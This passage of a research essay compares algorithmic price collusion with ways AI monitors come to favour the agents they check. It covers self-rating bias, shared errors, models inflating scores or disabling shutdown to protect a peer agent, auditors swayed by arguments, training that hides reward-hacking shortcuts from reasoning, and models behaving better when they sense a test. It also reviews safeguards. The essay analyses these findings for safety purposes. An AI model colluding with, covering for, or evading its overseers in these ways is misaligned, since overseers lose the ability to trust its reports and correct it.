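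This should help people who suspect an agreement but have no direct proof. It probably wouldn't help much against sellers who never agreed to anything and whose separate programs learned not to undercut each other.

New York went further on rents, with a law that forbade landlords from setting them on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on speech, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, temporarily blocked that provision. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. A state may restrict such speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose, and the judge thought RealPage was likely to show that this one didn't.

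She called the decision a "close call", and it is not final. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that New York has asked her to reconsider and RealPage has urged her not to. If the reasoning stands, it could also weaken other laws that restrict pricing recommendations. Devlin thinks laws on personalised prices, which vary by customer, are among those at risk.

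### Judging sellers by their prices

Rules on shared data and software don't cover competitors who share neither. The remaining option is to judge pricing agents by the prices they produce. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring firms to prove that an agent competes before letting it make market decisions.

Testers would run the agent in simulated markets and measure its prices and profits, ignoring what it wrote about its intentions. They would pair it with copies of itself, with known colluders and with known competitors. The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. A certificate would cover only one wording of the agent's instructions, and any change would void it. Fish and colleagues found that a few ordinary sentences in the instructions substantially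 changed what GPT-4 charged, which supports this condition.

The paper acknowledges that an agent might recognise the test and compete only while it lasts. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly used software that detected emissions tests and turned on full pollution controls only during them, which regulators exposed in 2015.

The main objection to judging outcomes is that high prices are often lawful. A remote petrol station may charge more because deliveries are expensive or the nearest competitor is an hour away. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's electricity market, limits on the power lines kept some bids high without any retaliation. A regulator usually doesn't know exactly how customers would respond to a different price, so it can't calculate the competitive price and penalise any price above it. If it tried, it would punish some firms that had priced independently.

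The certification paper accepts this objection to penalties imposed after the fact and uses it to argue for testing in advance. In a simulation, the testers set the costs and the demand, so they know the competitive price. If an agent charges more, they can rule out higher costs, such as expensive deliveries, as the reason.

But a failed test would still not prove that the agent had done anything forbidden to a human manager, who may lawfully watch competitors and decide that a price cut isn't worthwhile. The paper argues that the law tolerates this only because people find tacit collusion hard to sustain and courts find it hard to prove, and that AI agents remove the first difficulty. This is partly right, but people in laboratory experiments often collude tacitly when there are only two sellers, so the difference between managers and software is too small to support the argument.

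A better reason to treat software differently is that regulators can test it. They can run the same agent a thousand times against chosen rivals, which they can't do with a manager. A firm that had to adjust its agent before using it would also lose much less than one fined for prices it had set independently.

Regulators would not need to estimate competitive prices if they banned software from responding to rivals' prices at all. But some of Eschenbaum and colleagues' programs charged high prices even without information about rivals' prices, and a ban would also stop sellers from matching a competitor's discount, one of the main ways competition lowers prices.

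## How AI monitors come to favour the AI they check

Two competing sellers both earn more when prices stay high, but an AI monitor usually gains nothing from letting another agent's fault pass. Researchers have still found models judging work too leniently when the work was their own, when they made the same mistakes as the model they were checking, when a low mark would have led to another model being shut down, and when the model under review argued its case.

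### Models that rate their own work

Developers often have a model check its own work because this is simple and cheap. For example, a coding agent might change a program and then judge whether the change is safe to merge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how strict such checks are in ten models. It defines self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

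Khullar and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of the same piece of work in three tests, so the work's quality can't explain differences between the ratings. In the baseline test, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it. In the "previous turn" test, the work appeared in the model's last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" test, the model did the work and rated it in a single reply.

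One task was to fix bugs in real software, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, it ranked a random working fix above a random failing one 99 percent of the time. That figure fell to 92 percent in the previous-turn test and 89 percent in the same-turn test. The bias raised the ratings of failing fixes the most.

In one test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change to a program when it was presented as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Large shifts towards leniency were five to ten times as common as large shifts towards strictness. Letting models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

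Telling a model who had written the work made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the instructions named the model itself, another model or nobody. In the coding tests, the bias also mostly disappeared when the researchers put another model's work in the rater's previous turn. So the bias seems to depend on the model having produced the work in that conversation. A monitor deliberately protecting itself would presumably also have given higher ratings to work it was told was its own.

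This bias looks more like the unconscious bias of human auditors than bribery. In the car-accident experiments, people judged more fairly if they read the case papers before learning which side they were on. Similarly, a model in a new conversation has no side to take. Khullar and colleagues think the bias is very unlikely to share a cause with deliberate collusion, although the principal gets the same misleading report in both cases. They also warn that such a failure is not decisive evidence that a model is scheming.

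The usual way of testing monitors can easily miss the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked GPT-5's fixes correctly 99 percent of the time even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own. A developer that tested a self-checking model only on fixed examples, which most synthetic attacks are, would therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work. But the experiments used short, simple tasks, and the effect might be weaker or stronger in an agent's long working sessions.

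Not all developers rely on self-checks. According to *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), OpenAI's Auto-review has a separate agent approve actions that cross a sandbox boundary. Anthropic has tested a self-assessment in which Claude flags possible misuse right after it replies, the same position as in the previous-turn test. The self-assessment's developers say it is not yet a reliable monitor of Claude's own conduct.

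### Whether models prefer their own answers

A monitor that reads work in a new conversation could still recognise its own model's style and favour it. Several studies have reported this self-preference, finding that models pick their own answer too often when comparing it with another. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that many of these models simply couldn't tell which answer was better. A model that got a question wrong is probably also a poor judge of other answers to it.

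Researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier studies and added a control. Where a judge had compared its own answer with a better one, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge was as likely to pick the other model's answer as its own, it was not favouring itself.

On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave its own wrong answers a 35.5 percent chance of being the better ones, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from Alibaba, gave its own wrong answers a 62 percent chance, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4, which had appeared to favour its own news summaries, favoured other models' inferior summaries even more.

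51 percent of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, and the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured bias. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks, and larger models tended to show more of it. The results for subjective tasks such as translation are less certain because other language models decided which answer was better.

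Most of what looked like favouritism was therefore ordinary error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found a similar link between a model's ability and its judgement. A large model compared two versions of a smaller model's answer, one of them written using a user's feedback. The large model picked the version with feedback 87.7 percent of the time when it could have improved the answer by itself, but only 72.2 percent when it couldn't.

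A bad answer that gets past the monitor harms the principal equally, whoever wrote it. But hiding the writer's identity from the monitor helps only when the monitor favours answers because they are its own, not when it fails to recognise the error.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A monitor from another company may still miss a model's mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

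Having the same developer made models only about two to seven percentage points more likely to agree on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested how this affects a grader by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. Graders therefore overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked some right answers wrong.

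In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One of the graders, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. The Llama model had scored higher than the small Qwen model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 percent against 41 percent.

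Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. They compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. Shared errors could explain much of the effect without any favouritism, because a grader with no answer key has to rely on its own answer and will approve a mistake it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, developers may therefore depend more on AI monitors while those monitors become less independent.

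Forecasts show even higher correlations, but these are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three good forecasters each give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, all three are wrong by the same amount, even if none of them reasoned badly.

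Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper suggests possible reasons, including shared training and criteria that left some conventions unstated, but its data can't show which ones apply.

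### How much a different family of models helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families. In one set of tests, they took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

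Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The joint-miss formula helps explain why the benefit is so small. If two checkers each miss 20 percent of faults, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint misses from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's miss rate to 15 percent reduces joint misses to 6.8 percent. So a somewhat better monitor from the same family can reduce joint misses more than an equally fallible one from a different family. Joint errors in the study ranged from 0.5 percent for the best pair to 29 percent for the worst, a much larger difference than the one between the averages.

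Adding monitors has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

Principals normally can't count the faults that both checkers miss, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some of them. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they share an error, whichever sentence is true. In the models' written verdicts, this method could prove that at least 11 percent of the claims both models accepted were false, while the true share was as high as 37 percent.

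The method can't detect an error when both models accept the false sentence and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent. It would also be harder to use on agents' transcripts, because a record of a coding session has no obvious opposite.

### Graders that spare another model

A grader can also see that work is bad and pass it anyway. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) gave eight models office tasks that affected whether another AI agent would be shut down. In one task, the model had to score 20 of the other agent's answers, chosen because they deserved to fail, and the agent would be retired if the total was low. The model could also learn how well it had worked with that agent before, with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good partner and 2.1 for a bad one.

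All eight models sometimes protected the other agent without being told to. Some inflated the agent's score. In other tasks, models switched off the shutdown mechanism, behaved honestly only when they expected to be monitored, or copied the agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) to another server. They sometimes protected uncooperative partners, but protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99 percent.

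Unusual prompts can produce dramatic results in experiments like these. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind had traced earlier reports of models resisting their own shutdown largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Fortune that its prompts did not mention peer preservation. But the models had a record of their relationship with the other agent, which most monitors would not have.

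Other researchers repeated some of the experiments with five of the models and found the same tendency in most scenarios, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. They also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models they tested this way, they found no significant difference between protection of the human and protection of the AI.

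This is evidence against the idea that the models were loyal to AI as such. They may instead have learned from human writing that it is unkind to make a colleague lose their job, and applied this to a program they treated as a colleague. The replication also found that in 99 percent of the runs where Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, misbehaved, its private reasoning mentioned that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. Another model sorted these transcripts, and the analysis seems to have concentrated on the file-copying tasks, so the finding may not apply to graders.

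Peer-preservation resembles a bargain more than self-attribution bias does, because the grader appears to have a reason to misreport. But the other agent offered no payment and made no threat. The closest human case is an examiner who passes a friend's work out of sympathy, perhaps without being asked.

Models also differ in whether and how they avoid shutting down a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested four models and found that some worked around their instructions, some refused on principle and some complied fully. When a model refuses, the principal gets no grade and knows it, but an inflated grade looks the same as an honest pass.

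Agents also do not always protect one another. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems. One agent discovered how to fool the automatic grader, and the trick spread. Fourteen agents cheated, but 24 refused and acted as checkers, for instance by warning the others or filing bug reports. The remaining 62 never noticed the trick.

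The 24 agents stood to gain from reporting the cheats, because every problem a cheat "solved" disappeared from the pool that honest agents were working on. Unlike Potter's graders, who had a stake in a shared history, they had no stake in common with the cheats. Their reports did little good because nobody read the feedback channel during the experiment.

### Auditors that accept an explanation

Human auditors usually discuss their findings with managers before they report, and an AI auditor may also hear from the agent it is checking. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan tested how a reply from the agent affects the auditor's verdict. The 150 cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and what a developer should disclose about a model. In each case, the evidence fell just short of what the policy required.

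One model, the actor, made a decision and set out its evidence. A second model, the auditor, gave an initial verdict on the decision. In most versions, the actor then replied before the auditor gave its final verdict. Krishnan counted a failure when the auditor first objected, the actor supplied no new evidence, and the auditor still found the decision compliant in the end.

This happened in about 12 percent of cases. The rate fell to 4 percent when the auditor was reminded to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polished explanations in place of evidence. Without a reply from the actor, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases, but a true rate of 12 percent would still produce that result about 4 percent of the time. The evidence that the reply caused the failures is therefore reasonable but not strong, and the percentages are based on only a few verdicts.

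In one example, the actor wanted to approve a model that met its overall target but did worse for small-business customers. Under the policy, such weaknesses mattered unless the developer had disclosed them or had an approved way to reduce the harm. The auditor objected at first. The actor admitted the gap in its evidence but argued that the company could approve the model, disclose the weakness and leave the rest to later testing. The objection then became a caveat in a favourable report.

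Some of these changes may have been justified. A promise to disclose a weakness is at least relevant to a policy that excuses disclosed weaknesses. Krishnan accepts that new reasoning about old facts can be legitimate and that the line between evidence and rhetoric is hard to draw. All the failures that remained after the reminder were in the disclosure cases, particularly those where the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. Seeing that reasoning let the actor aim its reply at the point the auditor had left open.

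The auditor behaved more like an accountant who finds a client's arguments a little too convincing. It had already seen the problem, so a shared blind spot does not explain its behaviour. It also received no offer and had not learned over many rounds that approving was rewarded. Unlike a human accountant, it had no client to please, and it may just have been inclined to agree with whoever had spoken last. Developers train assistants partly on people's approval, which can encourage that habit.

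Persuasion can also stop a model from mentioning a problem at all. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, an agent received differently worded requests to collude, and in the 55 cases where it complied, it never named the misconduct. The paper suggests that a model assessing itself in the same conversation might also miss the misconduct, although larger models may do better.

### When training rewards both for silence

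None of these experiments trained a monitor and an agent together, so none demonstrates the kind of tacit collusion that pricing programs learn. The pricing results come from two programs that learned together and both earned more when both prices were high. A monitor and an agent are in a similar position only if both score higher when the monitor lets a fault pass.

Suppose an agent has faked the result of a task. The table shows the reward that each would receive under two ways of scoring the monitor, with the agent's reward first:

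| How training scores the monitor | Monitor flags the fake | Monitor approves it |
|---|---|---|
| **On whether its verdict is right** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **On whether the task counts as finished** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If training rewards the monitor for correct verdicts, an agent that gets faked work approved gains at the monitor's expense. If training rewards both for every task marked as finished, the monitor will learn to approve everything. This is easier to learn than price collusion, because a seller that keeps its price high gives up the profit it could make by undercutting its rival, while the monitor gives up nothing by approving faked work. The monitor doesn't need to remember past rounds, value future rewards or face a threat of retaliation, and it would approve a new agent's faked work just as readily.

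Developers could accidentally reward a monitor for approving bad work. For example, they might reward a team of agents, including its reviewer, when the team's program passes an automated test. If the team can fool the test, the reviewer gets more reward for letting it do so than for objecting. Scoring a monitor on user satisfaction or on how quickly work gets done would have a similar effect.

Developers also have good reasons to train one model to do both jobs. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to solve coding problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. The model's checking could adapt as its solutions changed during training. The method improved results by 7 to 9 percent over ordinary reinforcement learning when the model generated several solutions and chose among them.

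Singh and colleagues gave the two roles separate rewards, each based on whether the solutions were actually correct. This removes the obvious reason to approve bad work, but they describe another possible failure, the "empty solution loop", in which both roles drift towards an easy outcome. For example, a blank solution is very easy to judge, so a model could earn points as a checker by doing badly as a solver. The checker's reports would be accurate, but the principal would get no useful work.

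An agent and a separate monitor model could in theory learn to collude tacitly, even if the monitor is scored accurately. The agent could make most of its work easy to judge, which would raise the monitor's score, and the monitor could let an occasional fault pass in return. The monitor would lose a point for each fault it let pass, so it would have to learn that the agent's later work made up for the loss. Like the pricing programs, it would need to deal with the same agent repeatedly, have a record of that agent's past behaviour and value future rewards highly. A monitor that judges each transcript separately has no such record.

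## Safeguards that assume a monitor with something to lose

Many of the safeguards for human auditors rely on people wanting to keep things like an income, a licence or a good name. A monitor that judges each transcript separately is hard to collude with, but it is also hard to reward or threaten because it has no later work to gain or lose.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the tools that governments and companies use against collusion and proposes AI counterparts. It includes no experiments, and some of the counterparts work quite differently from the originals.

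### Pay and fines

Pay and fines both rely on people wanting money, and the no-bribe condition compares the two combined with the bribe. The European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, and managers elsewhere could consider that fine before fixing prices.

The nearest equivalent for a model is its score in training. Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering an agent's score when it colludes, including its score for the earlier steps that led to the collusion. AI researchers call this score a "reward", but the model doesn't receive anything it can keep. The training program only uses the score to adjust the network. Rewarding a monitor for correct flags makes it more likely to flag correctly, but doesn't give it anything to lose.

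After training, a monitor encounters the threat of a fine only as words in its instructions. Those words can still affect a language model, because it has learned from many texts about how people respond to fines. But the effect may be small, as it was when one copy of a DeepSeek model fined the sellers in the pricing experiment described earlier.

### Licences and reputations

Losing a licence costs people future income and keeps them away from the work. The World Bank barred Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project, which also served as a warning to other contractors.

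Idowu and colleagues propose similar bans for AI agents. A platform could take away an agent's tools, limit it to low-stakes work, or remove it temporarily or permanently. Removing an unreliable monitor protects the principal even if the monitor doesn't care, because that monitor can't miss any more faults. But banning one monitor won't make others more careful, as banning a human auditor might.

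Auditors protect their reputations because they want future clients and, often, the respect of their colleagues. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving each agent a trust score based on its past conduct and sending less valuable work to agents with low scores. A developer could use such scores to choose between monitors. DeAngelo argues that an auditor with many clients stays honest for fear of losing them, but this holds only if the auditor cares about future work. A monitor that doesn't know its score, or doesn't value later work, has no reason to protect its reputation.

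### Whether it is still the same monitor

Bans and reputations also work only if the principal can recognise the offender later. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, alter or reset an AI agent at almost no cost. If a platform bans Model A, its developer could change the model's parameters by 1 percent and release it as Model A.1 with a clean record. There is no accepted standard for how much a model must change before it counts as a new one.

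People can also escape a firm's bad reputation. The former Arthur Andersen auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiment did so by joining another large firm, but they kept their memories and professional records. A reset agent may still have the habit it was penalized for, with no memory or record of the penalty.

Copies also make it less clear whom to punish. A developer may run thousands of copies of one monitor at once. If one copy misses a serious fault, the others haven't made that mistake, but they run the same network and probably would. Withdrawing every copy is therefore sensible, even though it would be unfair to ban an accountant for a colleague's mistake. The developer would be treating the failure as a product defect and wouldn't need to decide which copy to blame.

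A useful record would cover one version of the model with one set of instructions, like the proposed certificates for pricing agents. A developer can keep such records for its own monitors, but an outside customer may have to trust the seller's account of what has changed.

### Personal liability and job offers

Companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, so some governments also punish the managers responsible. After two Australian waste companies, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, agreed to raise their prices, a court fined the companies and sentenced their former chief executives, who also received fines and five-year bans on managing companies. Personal liability relies on managers' fear of disgrace, lost freedom and financial ruin.

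A neural network contains no obvious individual to punish, and Idowu and colleagues note that a collusive outcome is hard to trace to particular parameters or training episodes. A developer could threaten to delete the whole model, but it is unclear whether the model would experience deletion as a loss. If it did, the threat could backfire. Models in the peer-preservation experiments sometimes falsified scores to save another agent from shutdown, so a monitor that expected to be deleted for a mistake might have a reason to conceal it.

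Cooling-off periods make auditors wait before taking a job at a client, so that the hope of one is less likely to influence the audit. An AI monitor has no career, so there is no job offer to delay. A developer could bar a monitor's model from working as an agent for the same team for a year, but that probably wouldn't affect its verdicts.

### Penalties that change the model

A fine can deter managers from fixing prices without changing what they want, so some would start again if the fines were abolished. A penalty in training changes the model itself, making it less likely to produce the kind of output that was penalised. This change can last after the penalties stop, and it doesn't require the model to want anything or expect to be caught.

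Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, showed that such a penalty can reduce collusion. They simulated two competing platforms that each charged both buyers and sellers, much as a games service might charge both players and developers. Q-learning programs set the prices. Whenever a platform charged more than the average of the two, Chica and colleagues subtracted the following amount in the program's learning update:

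penalty = *ρ* × (own price − average price)

Without the penalty, the profit gain was above 70 percent in both tested versions of the market. It fell to about 30 percent when *ρ* was 0.2 in one version and 0.3 in the other. The programs had reached roughly the same level in a simpler market where customers didn't care who else used the platform, so the penalty removed the extra collusion but left the rest. Some larger penalties pushed profits below the competitive level.

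The penalty is zero if both platforms charge the same price, however high. If one charges 1.80 and the other 1.60, the first pays a penalty on the 0.10 by which it exceeds the average. The penalty probably works while the pricing programs are still experimenting, before they settle on a shared price, by teaching each of them that charging more than its rival is costly. Chica and colleagues say regulators would have to enforce the penalty for it to be effective.

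These programs weighted the next period's profit at only 5 percent of the current period's, so a fine due much later would hardly have influenced them. The penalty worked because it directly changed the estimates they used to choose prices.

The same directness is dangerous when training targets the wrong thing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives an example from a training run in which the scoring affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The model sometimes got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work.

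During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

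In a comparable run that hid the model's reasoning from the scoring procedure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run. The run was small and wasn't used for any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Training apparently made the model mention shortcuts less often without stopping it from taking them. The model need not have decided to hide them, as an employee who stopped mentioning shortcuts in e-mails after a fine presumably would have. The change also deprived any monitor of useful evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that a monitor was much better at catching such cheating when it could read an agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs.

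A developer that penalised a monitor for missed faults would face the same uncertainty. The monitor might learn to read more carefully or to flag almost everything, since either could reduce its penalties. If the developer also penalised false alarms, the monitor might learn which faults the developer usually fails to confirm and stop flagging them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers notice such side effects.

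### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency programmes rely on each cartel member's fear that another will confess first. The first firm to confess escapes punishment, and the others face heavy fines. In the truck case, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Even firms that would prefer to keep colluding may confess if they don't trust their partners to stay silent.

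Idowu and colleagues suggest offering similar immunity to the first AI agent that stops colluding and hands over its records. But an agent can confess only if it can tell that it is colluding. A pricing program that has learned to charge high prices by trial and error has a table of estimates, which doesn't identify any arrangement to report. Agents that did understand the offer might exploit it by taking turns to collude and confess.

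*Combating Algorithmic Collusion* (Banerjee, 2023) proposes a form of leniency that doesn't require a confession. An online marketplace promises to make up the revenue lost by the first seller that cuts its price, but only if other sellers then cut theirs. Suppose a seller cuts its price to $15 and sells 20 units, earning $300. Its rivals retaliate by cutting their prices, and it then sells 10 units at $14, earning $140. The marketplace pays it the $160 difference if it keeps its price in line with its rivals' and sells no more than 20 units.

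In theory, retaliation then costs the rivals money without hurting the seller they want to punish. Every seller wants to be the first to cut prices, so they fall to the competitive level and the marketplace never has to pay. In Banerjee's simulations with Q-learning programs, the rule often reduced the excess over competitive prices by 40 percent or more.

Banerjee rewrote the paper in May 2026 as *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, which uses neural-network programs and a different form of protection. Buyers commit in advance to a seller that makes a deep enough price cut, which guarantees that seller some sales during a price war. This lowered average prices from 11.75 percent to 6.23 percent above the competitive level, closing about 47 percent of the gap. When sellers had different costs, it closed about 36 percent.

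The programs never observed the scheme. Unlike MAN, they couldn't weigh an offer of protection. They only learned in a market where price cuts were more profitable. The method is therefore useful for programs without human motives, but the result doesn't show that a program can be persuaded to betray a partner.

The method may also depend on there being retaliation to protect against. In Banerjee's later experiment, the programs retaliated against a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices, and a large cut was unprofitable without the scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no real punishment rule in their Q-learning programs, although guaranteed sales could still favor undercutting. Protecting an AI monitor from retaliation would achieve nothing if it approves faked work because training rewarded approval, not because the agent it watches could retaliate.

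### Agents trained to report themselves

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026), from OpenAI's alignment blog, describes the nearest thing to a confession from a language model. The researchers trained agents to call a tool named `report_scheming()` whenever they secretly did something wrong. They generated examples from 45 artificial tasks whose instructions told the agent to pursue a hidden goal alongside the user's task. They then inserted a tool call beside each step that served the hidden goal and trained the model to imitate the edited examples. About 400 pairs of examples per model were enough.

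In 15 other test environments, the training sharply reduced the share of attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 56% | 6% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 33% | 14% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 41% | 9% |

The trained agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. They also reported many attacks that a separate monitor missed. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the monitor and let it wrongly flag 5 percent of innocent runs, it missed 38 to 46 percent of the attacks that the agents reported. The agents' reports were especially useful when each step looked normal, as when an agent hid a security hole in ordinary code. The monitor did as well or better on obvious attacks, such as downloading malicious software.

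Agents trained to report their own misbehavior also did so when nobody had told them to misbehave. In one test, an agent managing a company's e-mail discovered that an executive wanted to replace it. It could blackmail the executive, leak confidential information or cancel an emergency rescue. In these tests too, the trained agents misbehaved undetected less often, and training on more examples reduced this further.

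A leniency programme gives a guilty firm a reason to come forward, and the firm decides whether the offer is good enough. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, offered the agent nothing for reporting. It had no partner who might report first and no punishment to avoid. They trained it to report habitually when it misbehaved, without trying to make it more honest or change its goals.

Trying to change more of a model's behavior can do more damage. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to ignore malicious hidden instructions, it also ignored harmless extra instructions, following only 4 percent of them instead of 97 percent. Adding a report was a narrower change and had fewer side effects.

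Lee and colleagues also describe a related method called Confessions, in which a model finishes its answer and then reports whether it did anything wrong. Training rewards the confession separately from the answer. This arrangement is closer to immunity, because an honest admission doesn't lower the answer's score. But the reward still works by changing the model during training, and a finished model doesn't have to be offered it again.

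An agent is less likely to report a hidden task when its instructions describe the task as routine work. A separate monitor catches some of these cases, and Lee and colleagues found that combining self-reporting with a separate monitor worked best. All three models are also much weaker than today's best.

The experiments trained the agents that did the work rather than their monitors. The same method might teach a monitor to disclose that it had deliberately left a fault out of its report. The method couldn't help with faults the monitor had failed to recognise, so it would do little to reduce correlated error.

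### Rewards for whistleblowers

Whistleblower rewards appeal to the desire for money, and legal protection reduces the fear of retaliation. Some American financial regulators pay informants a share of the fines they collect, and Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that these payments can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. Human whistleblowers may also act out of conscience or anger at their employer.

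The proposed AI counterpart to a whistleblower is an agent whose training rewards it for exposing collusion. An agent that only reads other agents' messages from outside is just another monitor. Human whistleblowers are valuable because they have inside knowledge, so an agent that works alongside the others would be a closer match. It could receive a reward whenever an overseer confirmed one of its reports.

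The bounty might lead the supervisor to forge evidence, a risk that Kofman and Lawarrée's model excluded by assumption. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could learn to file false reports against competitors. A human informant can produce e-mails or invoices, but an agent may offer only a summary or a probability, which is hard to check. If the bounty is too high, the agent may also score the most points by making accusations, and it will then neglect its ordinary work.

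An AI whistleblower doesn't necessarily need a bounty. In the Google DeepMind experiment with mathematics problems, 24 agents acted as checkers without a bounty, but nobody read their reports. A developer might gain more from ensuring that someone reads such reports than from designing a bounty.

### Whether models respond to incentives after all

This argument may underestimate language models. They have learned from a lot of human writing about rewards and punishments, and some behave as if they had goals. A model that wanted to avoid retraining, and understood that missing a fault could lead to it, might respond to a threat much as an auditor does. The identity problem would also matter less if the model cared what happened to later versions of itself.

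Some recent models behave differently when they think someone is testing them. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

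This could be an early sign of deterrence, since people also behave better when they expect an inspection. But the sentence mentioned no punishment. The model may simply have inferred from it that the user cared about honest work, and it could respond to that without fearing consequences. The result is tentative, as peralice says, and comes from a couple of days' work.

A better test would keep the model fixed and vary the chance of detection, *q*, separately from the size of the penalty, *F*. A monitor that conceals a fault might face a 10 percent chance of losing access to its tools for 100 hours, or a 50 percent chance of losing it for 20 hours, so the expected loss is 10 hours in both cases. A model that weighs expected losses should behave about the same in both, and more carefully if either *q* or *F* rises. A model that responds only to the mention of a penalty would behave the same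 whatever the values of *q* and *F*.

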